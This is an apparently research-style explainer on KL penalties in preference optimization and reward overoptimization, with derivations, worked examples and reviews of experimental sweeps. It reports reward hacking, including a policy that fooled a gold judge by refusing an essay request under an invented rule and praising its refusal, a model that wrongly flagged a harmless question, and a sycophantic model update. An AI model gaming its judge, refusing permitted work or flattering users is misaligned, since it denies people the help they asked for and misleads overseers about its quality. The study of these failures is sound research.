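# Adaptive KL regularization in preference optimization and its effect on reward overoptimization

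## Preference optimization, the KL penalty and reward overoptimization

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it where people can recognize a good answer but no program can score one, as with summaries or advice. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: first, developers train a model to follow instructions; second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them; third, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

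A reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly. If training optimizes against it for too long, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, a failure known as reward overoptimization. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the trained model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point. Adaptive KL regularization methods change the strength of this penalty, or the point from which divergence is measured, during training. The main question is whether they produce better responses at a given KL divergence or only change the divergence at which training ends.

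### Preference pairs and the reward model

The policy is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, y₁ and y₂, where a labeler chose y₁. Such labels are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), people picked the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on sentiment.

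The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into numbers. It assigns each response a reward r and sets the probability that a labeler picks y₁ over y₂ at

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers often start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimize −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) averaged over the pairs.

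Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase the reward. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman et al. introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy generates a batch of responses, and an update makes each token more or less probable according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than a second network, the value model, predicted. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper) and computes each advantage as the response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

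### KL divergence

For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability of response y under the policy and ρ(y) for its probability under the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over responses that the policy itself generates:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose only two responses exist, A and B. The reference model gives each 50%, and after some training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. A policy that always produced A would have a divergence of log 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum in this example.

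The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and averaging over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's gives 0.511 nats. RLHF penalties mostly average over the policy's responses. Lambert explains that this produces a large penalty wherever the policy puts substantial probability on text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

In practice, there are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples some from the policy and averages the difference between each response's two log-probabilities. This difference can be negative for a single sample, as it is for response B above (−1.61). *DeepSeekMath* uses the estimator ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1, which is never negative. It gives 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B, and its average under the policy is again 0.368.

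### The penalized objective and its optimum

RLHF maximizes expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, ρ).

The multiplier β is the KL coefficient. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps some randomness in the responses and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent.

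The best policy for this objective has a closed form. For one prompt, J(π) is Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − r(y)/β].

The bracket equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). That denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its own sum, Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), and name the result

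q(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π, q) − log Z. The term log Z does not depend on the policy, and KL(π, q) is zero when π = q and positive otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore q, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

In the two-response example, suppose r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 73% and has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference model. These values rise to 88% and 0.33 nats at β = 0.5, and to 99.995% and 0.69 nats at β = 0.1. They would be the same even if A were not actually the better response. The optimal policy depends on the reward and the coefficient only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Coefficients from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the reward scales match.

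When β is zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the penalty is useful even when the reward has no errors. They interpret the formula for q as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

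In practice, training only approaches q. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a reward function they knew exactly by sampling many responses from the reference model and reweighting them. Their PPO policies fell well short of this optimum after two million training samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

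r(y) = β log(q(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response and very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Put the policy in the place of q, and the loss for training a reward model becomes a loss on the policy itself:

L = −log σ( β log(π(y₁)/ρ(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/ρ(y₂)) ),

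averaged over the pairs. This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. When training starts from the reference model, both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of log 2. Each gradient step then raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward, β log(π(y)/ρ(y)), ranks the wrong way round.

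In DPO, the coefficient β scales the log ratios between the policy and the reference model. The loss contains no KL term, and the method generates no responses on which to measure one. At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 requires the policy to raise the odds of y₁ over y₂ by a factor of 2.7 compared with the reference model. At β = 0.1, the same gap requires a factor of about 22,000.

### Why a learned reward fails, and how to measure the failure

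A reward model usually learns from responses that the starting model wrote. As the policy moves away from the starting model, it produces text unlike that training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will reward length itself, and optimization will keep lengthening answers after extra words stop helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

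The proxy reward (the learned score that training optimizes) can fail outside the training data. A milder problem occurs when it equals the true reward plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, so the true reward rises less than the proxy score. Under certain assumptions about the noise, the true reward still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain why responses get worse, whereas failure outside the training data can.

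Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. In overoptimization, the policy really does improve on the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong measure. Lambert's examples include an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. Preference data that puts too much weight on supportive answers can reinforce such behavior.

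Finding the point where optimization stops improving responses and starts making them worse requires trustworthy scores for many responses throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. Because the experiment treats the gold score as the true reward, any gap between the two scores is the proxy's error. As the policies diverged from the initial model, the gold score first rose and then fell.

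A method's reward-KL frontier is the highest gold reward it reaches at each KL divergence. An adaptive method that raises this frontier improves on a fixed penalty more than any change of stopping point could. If the frontier is unchanged, the method has only selected a different point on it.

Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used a sentiment classifier similarly, as a mock labeler. In their experiments with human labelers, people preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model copied whole sentences in 71% of cases. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A gold model fitted to those labels would have given copying a high score, so it would not have exposed the problem.

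### Distance from the reference, size of each update, and stopping

Writers use "KL control" for mechanisms that do quite different things. Two of them appear side by side in the GRPO objective, which for each token has the form

min( s·A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β KL(π, ρ), with s = π/π_old.

A is the advantage, and π_old is the policy that generated the current batch. The first term, which comes from PPO, limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than the fraction ε (commonly 0.2) in the direction its advantage favors, the term becomes constant and contributes no gradient. But the next batch uses a new π_old, so the clip doesn't limit the total change across batches. Ten batches that each raise a probability by 20% multiply it by about six, and only the β term penalizes that accumulated change.

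The term "adaptive KL penalty" can be confusing because the divergence may be measured from different policies. Schulman and colleagues also tested a penalty by this name on simulated robots, but it measured divergence from π_old, the policy before the update, with targets between 0.003 and 0.03 nats per update. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold divergence from the reference model at a target of 6 or 10 nats over a 24-token continuation.

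The clip often has no effect in language-model training. With one gradient step per batch, π still equals π_old when the step is computed, so s is exactly 1. *DeepSeekMath* used that setting with β = 0.04, which left the KL penalty as the only explicit restraint. Other setups take more steps per batch; Lambert lists 16 for DAPO, a later relative of GRPO, and four for the smaller Tülu 3 models.

PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so it accumulates over the response, while GRPO adds it to the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, gives this difference as a reason for preferring GRPO, because a cumulative penalty may limit the length of responses and so hinder long chains of reasoning.

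A stopping rule ends training at a chosen step, at a chosen divergence, or when a held-out score starts to fall, without changing the objective. Without a penalty, the policy would collapse if training continued, and the rule stops training before that happens. A penalized policy moves toward q instead, so it could in principle be trained indefinitely. The two methods can still give similar results, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty's effect on gold reward was similar to that of early stopping.

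### What can be varied

The first adjustable quantity is β. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2 and best around 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Several recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally against relying on the penalty, because it limits the damage from a wrong proxy but "does not repair the proxy itself".

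The reference model can change as well. In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy becomes the new reference model at the start of each round, and the reward model continues training on the policy's recent samples mixed with 10% of older data. Resetting the reference model brings the measured divergence to zero but does not change the policy's distance from the initial model, so the two need to be tracked separately.

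With a fixed β > 0, the length of training determines how close the policy gets to q. With β = 0, the length of training, the learning rate and any clipping together determine how far the policy moves.

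## What a fixed KL coefficient does to true reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.099 and C with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The proxy reward matches the true reward for A and B, which make up 99.9% of the reference model's output, but is far too high for C. A developer who checked the proxy on a few hundred samples from the reference model would probably miss the error.

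If training with a fixed coefficient β fully converges, it produces the optimal policy q, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. For this prompt, q is as follows.

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
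| 0.8 | 0.699 | 0.268 | 0.033 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.108 | 0.857 | 2.68 | −1.61 | 5.68 |

At first, weakening the penalty raises true reward, because most of the probability that leaves A goes to B. By β = 0.5, C has a fifth of the probability, which cancels B's entire contribution. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show when true reward starts to fall. As 1/β grows, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true and proxy reward under q. Weakening the penalty therefore raises true reward as long as the responses that the proxy favors tend to have higher true reward under the current policy. Here the covariance reaches zero near β = 0.81.

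The best β gives a true reward of about 0.20. A policy trained on the true reward could reach 0.33 at the same divergence of 0.21 nats. No value of β achieves this when training on the proxy, because β only controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy in the direction set by the proxy.

### A scaling law for gold reward

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to measure this rise and fall in real language models. They followed the InstructGPT setting, starting from GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

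They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

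PPO: R = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d).

The fitted constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the gain per unit of distance and b is the rate at which that gain declines. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL. The PPO formula is less plausible near the initial model, where it implies an infinite slope.

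The location of the PPO peak follows from the derivative, a − b log d − b. Setting this to zero gives

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gold reward equals b times d. Gold reward falls back to the initial model's level at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. If a/b were 3, for example, gold reward would peak at 55 nats and would have lost all its gains by 403.

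For PPO, a was almost the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The KL at which true reward peaks depends exponentially on a/b, so modest improvements in the reward model can move the peak a long way. Raising a/b from 3 to 3.5 with a held constant would move the peak from 55 to 148 nats and increase the maximum true reward by 41%. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

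The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The right stopping point in these experiments therefore depended mainly on the reward model rather than on policy size.

PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimization two different methods have applied. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A claim that an adaptive method reaches more reward per nat than a fixed penalty is therefore harder to support if the two runs also use different optimizers.

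### The penalty and early stopping

All of those PPO runs used a KL coefficient of zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The divergence leveled off during training with larger coefficients but kept growing with smaller ones. The gold reward at any given divergence, however, was the same for every coefficient. The researchers compared the penalty to early stopping because the penalized runs followed the unpenalized run's gold reward curve but ended at a lower divergence.

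The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, because q has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence from the reference. Training with the penalty therefore pushes the policy toward the most proxy reward it can get at a given divergence, but the penalty does nothing to favor true reward.

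A simplified model of training shows why early stopping and a KL penalty might produce the same policy. Suppose there is no reference penalty, but each update maximizes expected reward minus 1/η times the divergence from the *previous* policy, where η is the step size. The formula for q then applies to each update, with the previous policy in place of ρ, so the update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. After k updates the policy is proportional to ρ exp(kηr), which is the penalized optimum for β = 1/(kη). With η = 0.25, an unpenalized run on the three-response example passes through the table's β = 1 row after four updates, the β = 0.8 row after five and the β = 0.5 row after eight.

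Other optimizers can take a different path. Plain gradient ascent on the three unnormalized log-probabilities moves each response in proportion to its current probability, so the rare response C starts slowly. At first, B gains on A about twice as fast as C does, whereas on the path to q, C gains on A three times as fast as B does. An unpenalized run of gradient ascent, stopped early, would therefore have a higher true reward than a converged penalized run at the same divergence. PPO on a neural network follows neither path exactly, because training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. The equivalence with early stopping is therefore an experimental result about one setup, and it could fail in another.

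Gao and colleagues, who mostly used default PPO settings, likewise warned that the penalty result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They also pointed out that PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the initial model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

Lambert states the opposite as a general rule, that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though it may require more training steps. The experiment above is direct evidence against that rule in at least one setting. Some indirect evidence comes from *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which varied the coefficient for PPO and for a new algorithm on a summarization dataset and a dialogue dataset. The two algorithms gave very similar curves of final reward-model score against divergence from the fine-tuned starting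 model. But that score is the reward model's own, so it can't show whether responses got better.

### Later sweeps

The clearest case of a moderate coefficient performing best comes from Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*. They split a set of human preferences in half and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They used one model to train policies and held out the other to score them. They ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with ten KL coefficients. The held-out score was −2.86 at β = 0 and −2.77 at β = 0.1. It peaked at −1.85 at β = 0.2, then lay between −2.07 and −2.21 for coefficients from 0.25 to 0.4.

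The poor scores at low β are well supported, but the exact optimum is less certain. Each figure averages 400 responses, and individual scores in the paper's other PPO results have a standard deviation of about 1.8, which implies a standard error near 0.09, not counting variation between training runs. The held-out model is also a weak substitute for gold reward. It agreed with human choices only about 67% of the time. It also has the same size and architecture as the training reward model and tended to score responses the same way, and it would not reveal a flaw that both models share.

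The failure at low β also does not look like overoptimization, because the runs with little or no KL penalty scored roughly the same as LLaMA-7B with no preference training (about −2.73). Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores to unstable training. Across their hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased their reward.

The paper's own method, SuperHF, behaved differently. It samples 16 responses, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on it with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy reached its highest reward and began giving nearly identical answers to different prompts. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one such model replied that the conversation violated community standards. A KL coefficient of 0.35 lowered the reward slightly and left the diversity of responses almost unchanged. The penalty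 prevented a failure that did not show up in the held-out reward model's scores.

A more recent sweep found that none of the five KL coefficients it tried prevented reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the judge that scores it instead of writing better responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge in place of a conventional reward model. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge. Smaller judges were trained on its scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and then supplied the reward for GRPO. The sweep used an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without writing out any reasoning. Reward hacking was similar at KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

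This judge had agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary responses, with a reliability coefficient of 0.88 out of 1. Larger judges delayed the hacking and led to a higher peak, but every policy trained on a judge of this type was hacking severely by the end of training. Liu and colleagues describe the sweep as consistent with the earlier finding on KL penalties, but they compared how the runs behaved in training, not the gold reward at equal divergence. The sweep therefore shows only that these weights failed to prevent hacking, not whether they changed the frontier.

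In the same study, a policy also learned to fool the gold judge, which is a problem for every experiment that uses a gold model. This happened when the training judge did write out its reasoning. The policy's gold scores kept rising, and the problem was found by manual inspection. Asked for a 350-word essay, the policy refused, invented a rule against essays, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response 9 out of 9. Rising gold scores are therefore good evidence of improvement only if someone also reads the responses.

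Two other studies compared the penalty with other restraints. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to write summaries with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Gold reward peaked near 100 nats and then fell at β = 0.01, and it collapsed at β = 0.001. They then gave less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign under a small change to the reward model. At β = 0.01, this raised the final win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%. The final gold reward also exceeded the ordinary run's peak, so even perfect early stopping of that run could not have matched it. The reweighted method still needed a penalty, because it also collapsed at β = 0.001.

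In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried several KL coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter policy. Gold reward rose steadily only while the policy stayed close to the initial model. When they instead penalized tokens absent from the reward model's training distribution, gold reward kept improving at larger divergences. This seems to be because the proxy reward model was more accurate within that distribution, and KL divergence from the initial model tracks the distribution's boundary only loosely. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons between responses within the distribution and 58% of those between responses outside it.

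Results from outside preference training are also mixed. In *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether models can move through a scene to a target viewpoint, GRPO lowered the success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the drop but did not prevent it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied simulated environments whose scoring rules contain loopholes and found that a KL penalty changed the course of optimization only marginally.

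### What could reconcile the results

Much of the apparent conflict arises because a moderate coefficient can win a sweep even when every run lies on a single gold curve. In the three-response example, β = 0.8 beats both β = 1, which stops short of the peak, and β = 0.5, which overshoots it. So the moderate optimum in the InstructGPT paper does not contradict an unchanged frontier. A sweep can also show no effect if all its coefficients lie on the same side of the peak, which may have happened in the judge experiment.

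The effect of a fixed coefficient also depends on the length of training. A strong penalty stops the divergence from growing, and further steps then change little, whereas under a weak penalty the divergence may still be growing when the training budget runs out. In a short sweep, the weakest penalty can look best because no run has reached its peak true reward yet. In a longer sweep, the order may reverse. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, which leaves plenty of time for a weak penalty to delay reward hacking without preventing it.

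Optimizer stability is probably the main reason the *SuperHF* sweep looks so different from the 2022 result. If training breaks down without a penalty, adding one will raise both proxy and gold reward. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, GRPO with a penalty of 0.04 learned normally on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, but without the penalty its error grew during training. The penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch, not from a fixed reference model. This suggests that the benefit came from limiting the size of updates, which a smaller learning rate might also have done.

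The quality of the reward determines where the peak lies, and therefore which coefficient is best. Ono and colleagues found that their reweighting helped most when preference data was scarce, and that the advantage over ordinary training narrowed as data increased. The scaling law gives a rough idea of what fresh labels could be worth. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add, the final gold reward is

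R = d(a − b log d + b log k),

which is b d log k more than a single round would give. Gao and colleagues offered this as an extrapolation and did not test it. Changing the reference model between rounds may help too. In experiments reported in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering β from round to round beat a fixed β but fell short of resetting the reference.

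The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the quality of the reference model, because the penalty preserves the model's mistakes along with its correct behavior. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examined automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers. In one setting, ordinary training shifted the policy away from the wrong answers that the checker would have accepted. Raising β to 0.3 undid this improvement by pulling the policy back toward the starting model's mix of answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

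Tuning is the hardest explanation to rule out. Mukobi and colleagues varied only the KL coefficient and took the other settings from their best PPO run. Their standard coefficient was 0.2, so they had probably chosen the learning rate and batch size to suit it, and 0.2 performed best. A fairer sweep would retune the learning rate for each coefficient.

In GRPO, a constant β does not fix the strength of the penalty relative to the raw reward. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which has the same effect, apart from the overall step size, as leaving the rewards alone and multiplying β by that standard deviation. With β = 0.1, the effective coefficient on the raw score is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 2 points, but only 0.02 when it is 0.2 points. The penalty therefore weakens as the responses' scores converge. In the judge experiments, most policies trained without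 a penalty eventually scored close to the maximum of 9, so a constant β could have been constraining the policy less just when the judge had become easiest to exploit.

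## When a KL penalty can and cannot prevent overoptimization

Theory can show what a KL penalty must do under a given assumption about the reward model's errors, while experiments show what it did with particular reward models. The theoretical results depend on how often the reward model gives extreme scores and how wrong it is about responses that the reference model rarely writes. Most of the theorems describe the exact optimum of a training objective, which a real run may not reach, but a few hold for any policy and therefore for every checkpoint.

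### How a labeling accident makes true reward rise and fall

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain how ordinary preference data can produce a badly wrong reward for a response that labelers rarely compare. Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the reward model fits the data best by raising the third response's reward without limit, because no other label contradicts that result.

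The KL divergence and true reward of the optimal policy can be calculated for every β. Suppose that reward training stops early, with proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 3 for three responses, and that the reference model gives these responses probabilities of 30%, 69% and 1%. The policy's true reward is the probability it gives the first response. As β decreases, this rises from 0.30 under the reference model to a peak of 0.49 near β = 0.85, then falls to 0.32 at β = 0.5 and 0.07 at β = 1/3.

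As before, the policy's average true reward starts to fall when the covariance of true and proxy reward reaches zero. Here that happens when the overrated response has raised the policy's average proxy reward to 1.

This analysis assumes that training reaches the optimum for each β. If it does, the final policy depends only on the last coefficient in the schedule. Earlier coefficients can matter only if training stops short of the optimum, or if the reward or the reference model changes during training. Zhu and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their algorithm gradually replaces the human labels with the reward model's own predicted probabilities, which reduces the influence of pairs that labelers rarely compared.

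### Heavy-tailed rewards defeat every coefficient

The error in that example was finite, so a strong enough penalty could contain it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies for which no penalty is strong enough. They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. The proxy is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

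A power law gives the simplest case. Suppose a response from the reference model scores above t with probability t^(−a), where a > 1 so that the average score is finite. Choose a large t and build a new policy that gives the responses scoring above t a total probability of t^(−1/2), shrinking all other probabilities by a common factor to make room. Each high-scoring response becomes t^(a − 1/2) times as likely, so together they contribute

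t^(−1/2) · log t^(a − 1/2) = (a − 1/2) log(t)/√t

to the KL divergence. The other responses contribute a negative amount, since each becomes less likely. The total is therefore below a log(t)/√t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Meanwhile, the high scores add at least t · t^(−1/2) = √t to the average proxy reward, which grows without limit.

With a = 3 and a lowest score of 1, the reference model's average score is 1.5, and the new policies compare as follows.

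| t | Reference probability of a score above t | New probability | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 0.22 | about 150 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 0.034 | about 1,500 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | about 15,000 |

The true reward hardly changes. In the last row, the policy shifts only 0.0001 of its probability, so a true reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because it refers to an enormous proxy reward that brings almost no improvement, and the responses need not get worse.

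The proof moves a probability of c/t instead of t^(−1/2), which raises the average score by about c, for any chosen c. This works for every heavy-tailed proxy with a finite mean and requires no assumption about how the error relates to the true reward. The result also applies to language models because a model builds its response by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

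For such a proxy, the penalized objective has no maximum at any β, since the reward term grows while the penalty vanishes. A schedule that keeps β positive therefore never reaches a safe value. But the theorem proves only that these policies exist, not that training would find them. The first row of the table relies on responses that the reference model writes once in a trillion samples, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples. Kwa and colleagues expect training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

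They are more pessimistic about holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, though their argument here is informal rather than a proof. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the proxy reward but also add divergence, so the policy has to reduce divergence elsewhere to stay at the target. Once exploits account for most of the proxy reward, the policy loses less of it by lowering the quality of its normal responses than by exploiting the proxy less often.

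Capping the reward removes the problem. This is harmless if extreme scores are always errors, but not if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, if designers clipped the profits of a stock-trading agent, it would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

### Light tails help, but only with independent errors

With an exponential tail, a policy cannot exploit extreme scores in this way while keeping the KL divergence small. Suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability e^(−t). A policy that gives these responses a total probability p makes each of them p e^t times as likely, which adds about p(t − log(1/p)) nats of KL divergence. The gain in proxy reward is about pt. If the gain is held fixed as t grows, the KL divergence per unit of reward gained approaches one nat instead of zero. Raising the average score by 150, as in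 the first row of the table, would require at least 145 nats.

A general bound follows from the derivation of the closed-form optimum. Since KL(π, q) is never negative, every policy satisfies

E[r] ≤ β KL(π, ρ) + β log Z

for any β at which Z is finite. A heavy tail makes Z infinite at every β, so the bound is empty. With a light tail, it limits the proxy reward at each divergence, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. This holds for any policy, including every checkpoint along a training path. With an exactly exponential tail, though, Z is finite only for β > 1. Below that, each unit of reward costs one nat, for which the penalty charges less than one unit, and the objective again has no maximum.

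Limiting the proxy reward does not guarantee a gain in true reward. To guarantee one, Kwa and colleagues assume that the error X and the true reward V are independent as well as light-tailed. They prove that the true reward at the exact optimum then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided it has no upper bound. The optimum weights each response by exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), and under independence the second factor does not change the distribution of V. Training on the proxy therefore produces the same true reward at each β as training on the true reward would, but it uses more KL divergence. If V and X are normal with equal variance, the policy gets 71% of the true-reward gain available at the same divergence. Under these assumptions, reducing β always increases the true reward, so no schedule can reduce it too far.

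Assuming only that the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward does not rule out overoptimization. Suppose the true reward V is standard normal, and the proxy's error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with lucky errors, so in the limit, selecting for high scores cannot raise the average true reward above 1.

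To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

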